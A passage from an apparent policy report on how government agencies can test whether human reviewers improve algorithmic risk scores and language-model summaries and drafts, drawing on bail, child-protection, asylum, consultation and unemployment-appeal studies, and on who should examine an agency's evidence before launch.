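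Under realistic assumptions about the benefit of a visit, workers using the tool still did slightly better than this generous estimate of the algorithm alone. The difference was within the margin of error, so the trial does not establish that workers with the tool reduce harm more than the tool alone. The algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided workers did. This evidence is firmer because it does not depend on guessing outcomes.

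The researchers also asked whether the county should make workers investigate every child with a very high score, as Allegheny County has done with its own tool. Among children who scored 20 but whom nobody investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked unaided and 0.1 above when they had the tool. A mandatory rule might have helped the unaided teams, but teams with the tool were already finding most of the children the rule would have caught.

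### The Wisconsin bail trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores arrested people from 1 to 6 on the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A formula turns the scores into a bail recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the official who set bail saw the scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

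Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the interim data, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge did not see it and in about 25% when the judge did. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Grimon and Mills note that an earlier analysis of the interim data covered only one judge, so this result may reflect that judge more than judges in general.

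The final results, in Griffin, Danser and colleagues' *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), were similar. The tool changed decisions modestly. For example, among people who scored 5 for new crime, officials released 45% without cash bail when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. But 28% of people in the assisted group and 27% in the unassisted group were accused of new crimes, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly.

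Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. One is that the score predicted poorly, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released without cash bail but behave if they had to pay it. If that is right, even perfect advice and perfect review could not have reduced misconduct by much. An agency should therefore check that a decision can affect an outcome before using that outcome to judge the decision's reviewers.

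Prosecutors and defence lawyers in the trial also saw the scores, which could make the statistical method somewhat less reliable. A lawyer could have told a client about a high score, and the client might have behaved differently because of it. Such conversations probably had little effect, but an agency can avoid the problem by showing the output only to the decision-maker, where the law allows it.

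When Ben-Michael and colleagues treated the tool's recommendations as final decisions, the recommendations did worse than the judge, mainly because they would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. In the cases the judge decided unaided, the tool recommended cash bail in 36% of them, and the judge imposed it in 25%. A county that considered a missed court date several times worse than unnecessary bail might still prefer the tool, but the data were inconclusive on this point.

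The same method can test a system that wasn't part of the trial, if someone can run it on the old cases. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts about each defendant. That result is weak evidence about current models, but an agency could use the method to screen a replacement before paying for a new trial.

### Comparing cases around a cutoff

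Many systems change their advice when a score crosses a line. People who score just below the line closely resemble those just above it, so a sudden difference in how officials treat the two groups is probably due to the advice. Comparing the groups requires no experiment, but it is reliable only if nothing else changes at the line and staff cannot push a score across it, for instance by re-entering an applicant's details. It also measures the effect of the advice only for people near the line.

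Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already saw defendants' risk scores. In June 2011, they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants who scored below a cutoff, according to a summary of the study in Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023). Using this difference, Albright found that recommendations made judges more lenient. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, stresses that the predictions had not changed. Judges had the same information about risk as before, but the recommendations changed what they did with it. An agency that adds recommendations to a screen that used to show only a score should therefore test its reviewers again.

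The Kentucky result shows that judges responded to the advice, but it does not show whether their decisions improved. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from release to detention, and that result has the same limitation.

Virginia gave its judges risk scores for sentencing people convicted of felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. But in the published version, they detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Judges had systematically departed from the recommendations in ways that suggested they had other goals.

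Age seems to have been one reason judges departed from the tool. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool rated them as higher risks, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed the tool strictly, the largest change would have been relatively more imprisonment of defendants under 23. Someone who counts only reoffending would record a judge's leniency towards a 19-year-old as an error, though the judge may have understood the risk and decided that a long sentence was unjust.

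### Comparing stricter and more lenient officials

Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city, decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The study was not a randomised trial, but the judges worked rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant got was close to random for people arrested at the same time. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They released more than half of the defendants recommended for detention and detained 12% of those recommended for release.

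A judge may override an algorithm because he or she disagrees with it about who is dangerous, or because he or she wants to release more or fewer people. To isolate the first reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they asked how many people would have got into trouble if the court had instead released the 83% to whom the algorithm gave the lowest scores.

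Some of those low-scoring people were in jail, so their outcomes were missing. Differences in how often judges release people help to estimate what would have happened if everyone had been released. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80% see 12% of those they release get into trouble, and judges who release 90% see 14%. If the pattern continues in a straight line, a judge who released everyone would see 16%. That is the estimate for the whole group, including the people judges actually detained. It is more trustworthy when some judges already release nearly everyone in the group, because the line then extends less far beyond the data.

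The method assumes that judges are assigned effectively at random, that the line is roughly right, and that misconduct is the only thing judges should consider. The third assumption is reasonable in this city, where the law required bail judges to consider only misconduct, but it would not hold for sentencing in Virginia. Without the comparison between judges, the data were almost useless, because anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges could have been doing worse than the algorithm, depending on how detained people would have behaved if released.

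On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random ones. One in ten beat the algorithm. These judges overrode it about as often as the rest and for apparently similar defendants, so counting overrides would not have identified them. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a violent offence while on release.

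Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to measure any one judge's performance reliably. They therefore do not support letting only the best reviewers override the system, as an agency might want to do. They do support conclusions about the court as a whole, and perhaps about what to teach.

Measurements can also depend on when an agency takes them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed. A study that covered only the weeks before an election would have overstated how often these judges usually follow such advice.

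### Learning from a fault

A fault in a tool can provide a natural test of whether staff notice errors. In Allegheny County, a technical problem made the screening tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later calculated the correct scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

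This design comes closer than the others to measuring the detection rate, because it shows whether staff respond differently to good and bad outputs. It assumes that the fault affected cases regardless of anything else that influenced the decision, and that staff did not know about it. If they had known, they might have distrusted every score, and the result would not apply to ordinary work.

The Allegheny result is also narrower than it first appears. Staff could look up much of the history that the tool used, so they had a good chance of noticing when a score did not fit the file. But a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child, and staff may be less able to recognise this when the score fits the records but the records are misleading.

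In the Colorado trial, the tool was temporarily unavailable when workers tried to look up scores for 11% of the children in the assisted group. Those children's outcomes resembled the unaided group's, which makes it less likely that the benefit came merely from reminding workers to be careful.

### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree about whether people and algorithms work well together, but they mostly answer different questions.

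| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills, child protection | Teams with and without a score | Hospital visits | Less harm with the score |
| Griffin and colleagues, bail | Officials with and without a score | New crime, missed court dates, days in jail | No change |
| Angelova and colleagues, bail | Judges who see advice and the algorithm alone | New crime and missed court dates | Most judges worse than the algorithm |
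| Stevenson and Doleac, sentencing | Judges with and without a score | Public safety and incarceration | No detectable gain |
| Albright, bail | Judges with and without a recommendation | The bail decision itself | More lenient decisions |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues, child protection | Responses to correct and faulty scores | Whether staff followed the score | Staff resisted faulty scores more often |

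Much of the apparent conflict between the Colorado and mid-Atlantic city results arises because the studies made different comparisons. Grimon and Mills compared staff who had a score with staff who did not, while Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm alone, so both results could hold in the same office. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi accordingly treat whether the machine outperforms the judge as a separate question from how its advice affects the judge.

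The two bail studies that estimated how an algorithm would do alone disagree partly because they handled the release rate differently. In Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations as written, including a threshold for cash bail that was stricter than the judge's. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. A tool that ranks people well can still do badly if its threshold is in the wrong place.

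The extra information that staff have also matters. The Colorado teams had a new allegation that the tool could not read, and time to discuss it. The mid-Atlantic judges generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report, and the hearing usually lasted less than five minutes. The report contained some facts the algorithm ignored, and the best judges used them well, but most judges seem to have added more noise than insight. So an agency has to show that its reviewers use their extra information well.

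The choice of outcome can also favour either the reviewer or the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues scored judges on the outcome the algorithm was built to predict, which was fair because the law gave judges the same goal. Virginia's judges had several legitimate goals, and the tool addressed only one. In Colorado, the tool predicted removals but Grimon and Mills measured injuries, so workers could improve the result without following the score more closely.

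These explanations fit the evidence, but nobody has tested them directly. The studies also differ in tool quality, staff training and many other respects. A trial that varied one feature at a time, such as whether the reviewer hears new information before seeing the score, would be more convincing than comparing a child-protection team in Colorado with a bail court elsewhere in the country.

### Choosing a design

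The right design depends first on how many similar cases an agency decides and how soon it can observe the results.

| | Results appear within a year | Results take years or never appear |
|---|---|---|
| **Thousands of cases a year** | Randomise who sees the output and compare results for everyone in each group | Randomise, have experts decide a sample from both groups afresh, and check long-term results later |
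| **Hundreds of cases a year** | Run a joint trial with similar agencies | Use seeded cases and have experts re-examine real decisions |

In Wisconsin, about 25% of people in the interim data were accused of a new crime. To detect a fall from 25% to 22%, a trial would need roughly 3,100 cases in each group. An agency with 2,000 cases a year could finish in just over three years, but one with 500 would need more than twelve and would probably have replaced the system by then. Splitting cases evenly between the groups is quickest. If only 5% of cases go to unaided staff, the same test needs about 34,000 cases in total. An agency might therefore start with an even split, then keep sending a small share of cases to unaided staff to check for large changes.

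Having experts re-examine cases works when the file contains the right answer, as it usually does for a miscalculated benefit. For decisions such as bail, the agency needs either a result it can observe for everyone, such as a hospital visit, or a method that accounts for selective labels.

Randomising by case is most efficient if staff can treat each case separately. If what they learn on one case is likely to affect how they handle later ones, the agency can randomise whole teams or offices instead, though it will need many of them. When the same people or households have repeated cases, the agency should assign each person or household to a group once and keep them there.

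An agency that has already launched a system for everyone can still learn by comparing cases just above and below a score cutoff, if many cases fall close to the cutoff and staff cannot alter the scores. Comparing officials requires a large caseload, dozens of officials and close to random assignment of cases among them. If supervisors send the hardest files to their most experienced staff, the comparison will make those staff look worse than they are.

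To learn from unplanned faults, an agency should store what the system displayed in every case, the data the system used and the version that was running. It should also record the output when staff did not see it. Without those records, the agency could repair a fault like Allegheny County's and never find out whether its reviewers had noticed it.

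## Language models that summarise, draft and advise

The live studies of bail and child protection tested scores and recommendations, which a reviewer can accept or reject in one step. Agencies now also use language models to produce text, such as a summary of an interview, a draft ruling or an answer to a caseworker's question. They must still justify the system and prove that human review works, but they have to measure the system and the review differently, because a single sentence can be wrong in an otherwise correct text.

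There is often no single right text for a language model to produce. Consult, a tool from the UK government's Incubator for AI, sorts the public's answers to government consultations by theme. The Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a test in which two officials separately corrected the themes that Consult had given to each of 17,000 answers about benefit reform. Their final lists of themes were identical for only 65% of the answers.

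A summary can also mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose an asylum seeker says, on page 38 of her interview transcript, that the police arrested her brother after she fled. If the summary leaves this out, an officer can check every sentence in the summary against the transcript, find them all accurate and still miss the arrest unless they read page 38.

Details that a language model invents are visible in the text, but they read as smoothly as everything else. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed people about AI transcription tools in social work. One social worker described a tool that recorded suicidal thoughts when the client had mentioned none, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*.

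Confidence scores may not expose such errors either. Britain's Department for Transport built its own tool for sorting consultation answers and hoped to use the model's internal probabilities to warn staff about doubtful classifications. But the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the probabilities were close to certainty for every classification the team tried, including ones that reviewers considered wrong.

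### What a proper check costs

Suppose an officer needs 30 minutes to read an interview transcript. A tool produces a summary that takes 10 minutes to read, so it seems to save 20 minutes a case. If the officer also reads a share *s* of the transcript to check the summary, at the usual speed, the saving shrinks:

> Net saving = 20 − 30*s* minutes

| Share of transcript read | Minutes spent checking | Net saving in minutes | Chance of reading the passage with an omitted fact |
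|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 10% | 3 | 17 | 10% |
| 25% | 7.5 | 12.5 | 25% |
| 50% | 15 | 5 | 50% |
| Two-thirds | 20 | 0 | 67% |
| All | 30 | −10 | 100% |

The last column assumes that the fact could be anywhere in the transcript and that the officer does not know where to look. An officer who reads the whole transcript takes ten minutes longer than an officer without the tool.

Checking a summary for invented statements takes less time than checking it for omissions. If the summary makes 15 statements, each with a page reference that takes 40 seconds to look up, the officer can verify them all in ten minutes and still save ten minutes. But the references don't help the officer find omissions, because they lead only to what the summary includes. An agency could also have staff read the full transcript in a random one case in ten, which would add an average of three minutes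 a case. That would show how often summaries leave something out, but it would not protect the people in the other nine cases.

In 2024, two units of the Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK, piloted a tool that summarises asylum interviews. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares 334 cases in which staff had the tool with 95 in which they did not. Staff with the tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less on the transcript. Some users said they saved little time because the summaries had no references to the transcript.

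In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) says that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they do, the 23 minutes saved must come from reading faster or from not rereading the transcript later, and users did say that the summary worked as a refresher. The saving could also come from skimming. Staff logged their own cases in the pilot, so we cannot tell from its results which explanation is right. A record of which pages each officer opened, and for how long, would help to settle this.

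The same arithmetic applies in Nevada, where the state employment agency has bought a Google-run tool that drafts rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a ruling takes between 10 minutes and several hours without the tool. With it, a draft takes five minutes, and the referee who heard the appeal then needs 10 to 30 minutes to review it. So the tool saves no staff time on the simplest appeals and may add some. On the hardest ones it could save hours, but only if 30 minutes is enough to check a ruling that would have taken hours to write. A critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* thought the tool would save time only if the review was "very cursory".

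That may be too pessimistic for Nevada, because the referee has conducted the hearing and knows the evidence before seeing the draft. An official who was not at the hearing would have to read the file first. The referee's memory will also fade if the draft arrives weeks later, so the agency should test the review with the delay it expects in practice.

Social workers also remember the conversation they are checking, but Parker (2026), a director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, says in *Scribe and prejudice?* that some spent a few minutes checking a transcript or summary and others spent hours. She wants councils to reserve the time the tools save for checking. If managers fill that time with more visits instead, they remove the safeguard they rely on.

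### Approving a use, not a tool

Staff can use a language model for almost any task, whereas a risk score usually serves one purpose. Parker found that some social workers used transcription tools in internal meetings, others used them to dictate notes while travelling between appointments, and some also used the summaries. A council that approves "the transcription tool" approves all of these uses, even though a mistake in a child's file does far more harm than one in the minutes of a team meeting.

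The agency should therefore justify each use separately, even if the software has not changed. Each justification should state which documents the model receives, what text it produces, who reads that text, what decision it informs and how it will be checked.

The Home Office was right to evaluate its two asylum tools separately. The second searches for and summarises information about conditions in applicants' home countries. In a pilot with 50 decision-makers using the tool and 30 without it, users saved an average of 37 minutes a case. They still had to open the full policy document, which the department maintains and many officers use. If the tool often leaves out the same paragraph, someone is likely to notice. Omissions from a summary of an interview transcript may be harder to catch, because the transcript concerns one person and perhaps only one officer will ever read it closely.

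Consult shows that the accuracy an agency needs depends on the purpose. When reviewers corrected its work on another 70,738 answers, themes ranked by frequency moved by only half a place on average, and four of the 140 moved by more than two places. That is accurate enough to tell a minister which concerns people raised most often. The UK government therefore planned to use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, though they would still review the themes and could search the answers.

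A tool that sorts answers well enough to rank the headings is not good enough for finding the one answer that points out a legal flaw in the proposal, because misplacing that answer hardly changes the ranking. The Department for Transport's tool searches separately for rare points that matter for policy. A department that wants to promise it has considered every objection should test that search separately from the sorting.

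Nevada could likewise approve its tool for some appeals and not for others. It cannot justify the tool on efficiency grounds for the ten-minute rulings. The tool might save time on the long rulings, but those are also where Nevada most needs to prove that referees can find mistakes in the draft.

### Scoring errors against the source

An agency evaluating a system that writes text needs to count the errors in each text and judge how much harm they could do, whereas it can evaluate a scoring system by counting the wrong scores.

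| Type of error | Minor example | Serious example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out the name of the applicant's school | Leaves out an arrest that supports the claim |
| Invention | Adds a greeting that nobody spoke | Reports suicidal thoughts that the client never mentioned |
| Distortion | Gives a date as 3 March instead of 4 March | Turns "I was never a member" into "I was a member" |
| Wrong authority | Uses an outdated title for the right law | Applies the wrong law |

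The experts who score the summaries should read the source first and list the facts that could affect the decision. If they start from the summary, they are likely to miss the facts it omits. Suppose they list 20 facts, and a summary of 25 statements omits two of those facts and includes one invented statement. Its omission rate is 10% and its invention rate is 4%. An omitted arrest counts the same as any other omitted fact in these rates, so the agency should also report the share of summaries with at least one serious error.

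In the Home Office pilot, technical specialists judged 9% of the summaries inaccurate or incomplete. The department published one figure for both faults and did not say how serious they were. A 9% rate would be tolerable if the faults were misspelt town names, but not if the summaries omitted the main reason for the claim.

Scoring a tool's summary against a person's is quicker but less informative. The Department for Transport compared the themes its tool found in answers to 11 questions with themes that researchers had identified separately. The tool found 124 of the researchers' 165 themes, or 75%. Only half of the tool's themes matched any of the researchers'. The rest could have been inventions, trivial points or real themes that the researchers had missed. The department's automated comparison could not show which, so someone has to check the original answers.

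Some faults appear only when the agency compares many texts. Parker warns that a low-level but persistent gender bias in summaries might be harder for a social worker to spot than a plain inaccuracy. One summary might say that a man "cannot manage his medication", while another says that a woman with the same difficulty "manages with some support". A social worker who sees only one of the files could think its wording is fair.

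An agency can test for gender bias in a model's summaries without relying on reviewers. It takes a few hundred real records, copies each one, changing only the person's gender, and has the model summarise both versions several times. Experts who do not know which version is which then score how severe each summary makes the person's needs sound. If women's needs regularly sound milder, the agency should fix or replace the tool. Asking social workers to watch for bias would not help much, because they have nothing to compare each summary with.

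### Whether reviewers catch the errors

The public evaluations provide much more evidence about the tools than about the people who check them. In the Home Office pilot, specialists read every summary before staff saw it and withdrew the faulty 9%. This protected applicants, but it also meant that the pilot never tested whether decision-makers would notice the faults. A member of Parliament later asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching staff. Norris cited the duty to read all the evidence and the existing quality checks, but did not mention screening by specialists. The tool had gone into operation on 27 April 2026, the day before his answer, while arrangements for its continuing evaluation were still "being set out".

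Applicants might spot an omission that an officer misses if they could see the tools' output. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, the Home Office does not share the output with applicants or tell them that it uses AI.

Consult's evaluation involved far more checking, with 125 reviewers looking at 87,738 answers. Where one person reviewed each answer, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged 73% of the time. The Incubator for AI points out that this is higher than the 65% agreement between two reviewers, and concludes that the tool is at least as good as a human process.

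The comparison is weaker than it looks, because all the reviewers started from Consult's themes. If two people each changed a different quarter of a tool's labels, each would agree with the tool on 75% of the answers, but they would agree with each other on only 50%. The tool would appear more consistent than the people whether its labels were good or bad. To find out whether the labels were good, some reviewers would have to label the answers without seeing the tool's choices.

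The Department for Transport compared a tool's labels for survey answers with people's labels, using an F1 score. This score combines the share of the correct themes that the tool finds with the share of its choices that are correct, and a perfect match scores 1. The tool scored 0.75 against people who labelled about 9,100 answers without seeing its work, and 0.93 against researchers who edited its labels on 720 other answers. Some of that gap may be due to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point, and the department acknowledges the risk. But the two sets of answers came from different surveys, so nobody can say how much.

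Consult's reviewers added 19,047 missing themes and removed 6,498 unwarranted ones, a ratio of about three to one. They spent a median of 19 seconds on each answer, which is less worrying given that the answers that took 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words. Reviewers can notice omissions when the whole source fits on the screen beside the output, but this doesn't show that they would notice them when the source is a 50-page transcript.

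The evidence from social work comes from 39 interviews that the Ada Lovelace Institute conducted, mostly with social workers, across 17 local authorities. Someone caught the invented suicidal thoughts, but interviewees also described a child's file that still contained wrong names and a conversation about somebody's cat. These examples show that checking sometimes works and sometimes fails, but interviews cannot establish how often reviewers catch errors.

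In CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the head of social work in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, described a rule that staff must edit every note and reported time savings of up to nine hours a week. Such a rule does not prove that human review works, because an edit shows that someone opened the note but not whether they corrected a false statement or just changed the tone.

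An agency can directly measure how well officers catch errors in a model's summaries by planting some. It starts with summaries that experts have confirmed are sound, deletes an important fact from some, adds a false one to others and leaves the rest alone. The planted sentences should be as fluent as the model's own. If 20 officers each review 30 summaries, the test could include 100 summaries with a missing fact, 100 with a false one and 400 sound ones. That would measure the detection rate for each type of error to within about ten percentage points at best. At 40 minutes a review, the test would take 400 hours of staff time.

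The agency should report the detection rates for inventions and omissions separately. Officers who look up every reference might catch 80% of the inventions but only 10% of the omissions, and an average of 45% would hide how rarely they catch omissions. The sound summaries show how often officers introduce errors of their own.

### Whether the decision changes

The agency also has to look at the final decision, because checking a summary for errors doesn't show whether it does harm. The officer may find a missing fact in the transcript anyway, and even a flawless summary can do harm if it leads officers to stop asking questions.

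The Home Office tried to do this. Its quality team reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups and found that similar shares met the standard. The department did not publish the sample size. If 10% of decisions normally fell short, the comparison could have missed a difference of up to about seven percentage points, even if the team had checked every logged case. The department rightly calls for a larger evaluation. The public may not see all of the existing evaluation, because ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a ruling by Britain's information regulator, let the department withhold further information about how it evaluated the pilots.

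The Home Office interviewed staff to find out whether they relied too much on the summaries. None of the 11 people interviewed thought that the summary had influenced their decisions, but the experiments on risk scores that Green cites suggest that people are poor judges of such influence.

A test with closed files would give a better answer. Two randomly chosen groups of officers decide the same 50 files with the same transcripts, but one group's summaries include the key fact while the other's omit it. If officers read the transcripts properly, both groups should grant asylum about equally often. If the first group grants 60% of claims and the second 45%, the summaries are influencing decisions, even if the officers don't realise it. With 200 decisions in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

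Nevada's contract requires that state workers judge the tool's rulings correct nine times out of ten, though officials want to do somewhat better. At exactly 90%, referees would receive 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. If they corrected 40 and introduced no errors into the others, 60 people or employers would get the wrong result. To tell whether that is an improvement, the state should measure how often referees err without the tool on the same appeals. A draft could also count as correct if it reached the right result but cited the wrong law, which could cause trouble if the case went to court.

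The state tested the tool on old appeals and found that it sometimes cited the wrong law or failed to gather information from every document. The agency's director said both problems had been fixed. The tests delayed the launch. They examined the tool's rulings but not whether referees could correct them.

Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the agency's entry for an award, already reported that decision times had been cut by up to 75% and consistency had "significantly improved", although the agency was still preparing to introduce the tool the following year. The entry describes no sample or comparison group. An opinion article, The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, later reported that the tool is in use and that claimants cannot opt out.

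### When the model changes

A supplier may replace the language model that an agency rents. The Department for Transport had to rewrite its instructions to the model and evaluate the tool again whenever it changed or upgraded models. It also found that small changes in wording affected the results, so an agency may also need to retest a tool when its own staff edit the instructions.

The contract should require the supplier to notify the agency of changes and keep the old version available while the agency tests the new one. The agency can then run both versions on the same files and compare their serious errors. Because a model can produce different text each time, the agency should run every file several times, as the department did when it averaged five runs. The agency should also add new files regularly. The department admits that if developers keep adjusting a tool to do well on one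 set of examples, it may suit only that set.

Software can do some of the scoring. The department used a second language model to decide whether two themes meant the same thing. When first tested against human judgments, this model scored about 0.8 out of 1, which is accurate enough to show quickly whether an upgrade has gone badly wrong. Experts should still score the serious errors, since the second model may miss the same points as the first.

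As with face-recognition software, an upgrade can make errors rarer but harder to spot. Officers who often saw misspelt names in the old version's output, for example, would have been reminded to check it, whereas a new version might spell every name correctly but occasionally leave out an arrest. The agency should therefore repeat the full planted-error test whenever the kinds of error change, and run at least a small version after every change of model.

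### Systems that take several steps

Some tools complete several steps before anyone sees the result. *Consult*, the official record from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), lists five: the software judges whether each answer agrees with the proposal, generates topics, merges duplicates, rewrites the topics in neutral terms and assigns answers to them. Gizmodo reported that Nevada's tool searches a database of unemployment law and past appeals before it writes a draft.

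Consult and the Home Office tools follow a set procedure, whereas an agent chooses its own next step and may act in other systems, for instance by requesting a document or updating a claim. Evaluations of these tools therefore provide only indirect evidence about agents, but they show how early mistakes affect later steps.

If each of five steps is right 95% of the time and the mistakes are unrelated, all five are right only 77% of the time. The Department for Transport cites an experiment by Francis and colleagues in which a language model generated themes and then sorted answers into them. The best F1 score was 0.45, because the model could not assign an answer to a theme it had missed. The department's own tool scored 0.75 when it sorted answers into themes that people had written. The two tests used different data and methods, but the difference in scores supports the department's decision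 to have people correct the themes before sorting begins.

A referee who checks only the final text would miss some of these mistakes. When Nevada's tool failed to gather information from every document, the draft could still have read like a complete ruling, so the referee needs to know which documents the software opened.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls the necessary record "decision–action lineage". It traces a result from the source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation and decision to the action and its effect, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. For a benefits office, that record should contain:

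- the task, the person who set it, and the model version and instructions in use
- every document the software could reach, marked to show which ones it opened
- the exact output of each step, including drafts that it discarded
- every change it made in another system, with the earlier value and whether staff can reverse it
- what the reviewer saw, when they saw it and what they changed

The software should save this record automatically as it works. The Department for Transport's tool gives users an audit trail in which the model explains why it created or merged each theme. Users liked the audit trail, and its explanations can help them find questionable steps. But the model can give a plausible explanation for a mistake, so the record also needs to include the original answers and the themes as they stood before each merger.

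An agency also has to decide when the software must stop and wait for a person's approval. Merging two draft themes is easy to undo, but sending a letter that ends someone's benefit is not. A person should therefore approve the letter before it is sent, with the relevant documents on the screen as well as the agent's summary of them.

A full record can be too long to read. If an agent takes 60 steps and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, the check takes half an hour, and the reviewer will be tempted to skim, like an officer with a long transcript. The agency can plant an error partway through the record, such as a payslip left unopened at step 23, and see how many reviewers find it in the time they normally have. If few do, the agency should add an earlier stopping point or give the agent a shorter task.

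## Who examines the agency's case, before and after launch

Once an agency has tested a system and its reviewers, someone outside the team that wants the launch has to decide whether the results are good enough. That could be a colleague elsewhere in the agency, outside experts, an elected council, the public or a regulator. Agency employees tend to see the most evidence, but they tend to be less free to refuse approval than outsiders, who often see only what the agency sends them.

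| Examiner | What it can see | Independence from the agency | Power to stop the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewer | Code, data, case files and staff at work | Low, because both share the same leaders | Only if the official who signs agrees |
| Outside peer reviewers | Whatever the agency and its vendor share | Moderate, because the agency often picks them | Usually none |
| Elected council | A written report and the answers officials give in a meeting | High, unless its leaders commissioned the system | Yes, where a law requires its approval |
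| Public notice and comment | The published proposal | High | None directly, but a court may check that the agency responded |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | High, if its funding and appointments are secure | Varies, and often only after launch |

### Examiners the agency chooses

An internal reviewer can open case files, question the data scientists and watch a caseworker at work. But the reviewer's bosses may want the system. The AI policy of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, makes the same senior officials responsible for promoting the adoption of AI across the agency and for setting up independent reviews of all high-impact uses. Other people may carry out the reviews, but each system they reject makes it harder for those officials to promote adoption.

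An agency can also waive the review. FedScoop found that the Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived it for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the waiver probably did little harm. Quinn Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach and could indicate how well risk management is working.

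The outside experts who review Canadian systems have less to lose by criticising them, but the department picks the experts and decides what information to give them. Since the department doesn't have to test its human review, the experts may have no test results to examine. They can still ask why there are none, and the department should have to publish its answer.

Contracts can also keep evidence from outsiders. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* describes a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Federal Emergency Management Agency officials could not share some of a model's outputs with federal and state partners because the agency had not secured the data rights when it awarded the contract. An agency with a similar gap in its contract might be unable to show a peer reviewer the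 outputs its own staff are checking.

### Councils, the public and regulators

Green's model for local government is the surveillance ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. Before a city department may use a surveillance technology, it must give the City Council a report on the proposed uses, their impacts and how it will govern the technology. The city publishes the report, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before approving or rejecting the proposal. Councillors can ask how many errors the reviewers caught in the department's test without having statistical training, but they would need help to judge whether the test was fair.

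Green gives no figures on how often councils with such ordinances refuse proposals, and a refusal rate would be hard to interpret. A council that approves 19 of 20 proposals may be approving whatever it receives, or departments may have already dropped weak proposals because they didn't want to defend them in public. To show which is happening, a city would have to publish the proposals that departments withdrew and the conditions that the council imposed, as well as the votes.

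Politicians can also depend on the people they are meant to check. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed Dutch city where caseworkers use a tool called Avola to help decide who qualifies for welfare. City staff said that the aldermen, who are senior local politicians, commissioned Avola. The aldermen also approve or reject such systems before launch, and must rely on what the tool's manager and the staff who oversee algorithms tell them. An alderman therefore has a political reason to approve the tool and little independent information that would justify refusing it.

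For state and federal agencies, Green suggests a version of notice and comment, the procedure American agencies follow when they write regulations. The agency publishes its proposal, accepts comments from anyone, revises the proposal and explains how the final version responds to the comments. Courts often check whether the agency did this. If the agency published enough detail, a statistician or a former caseworker could point out that the test cases were too easy.

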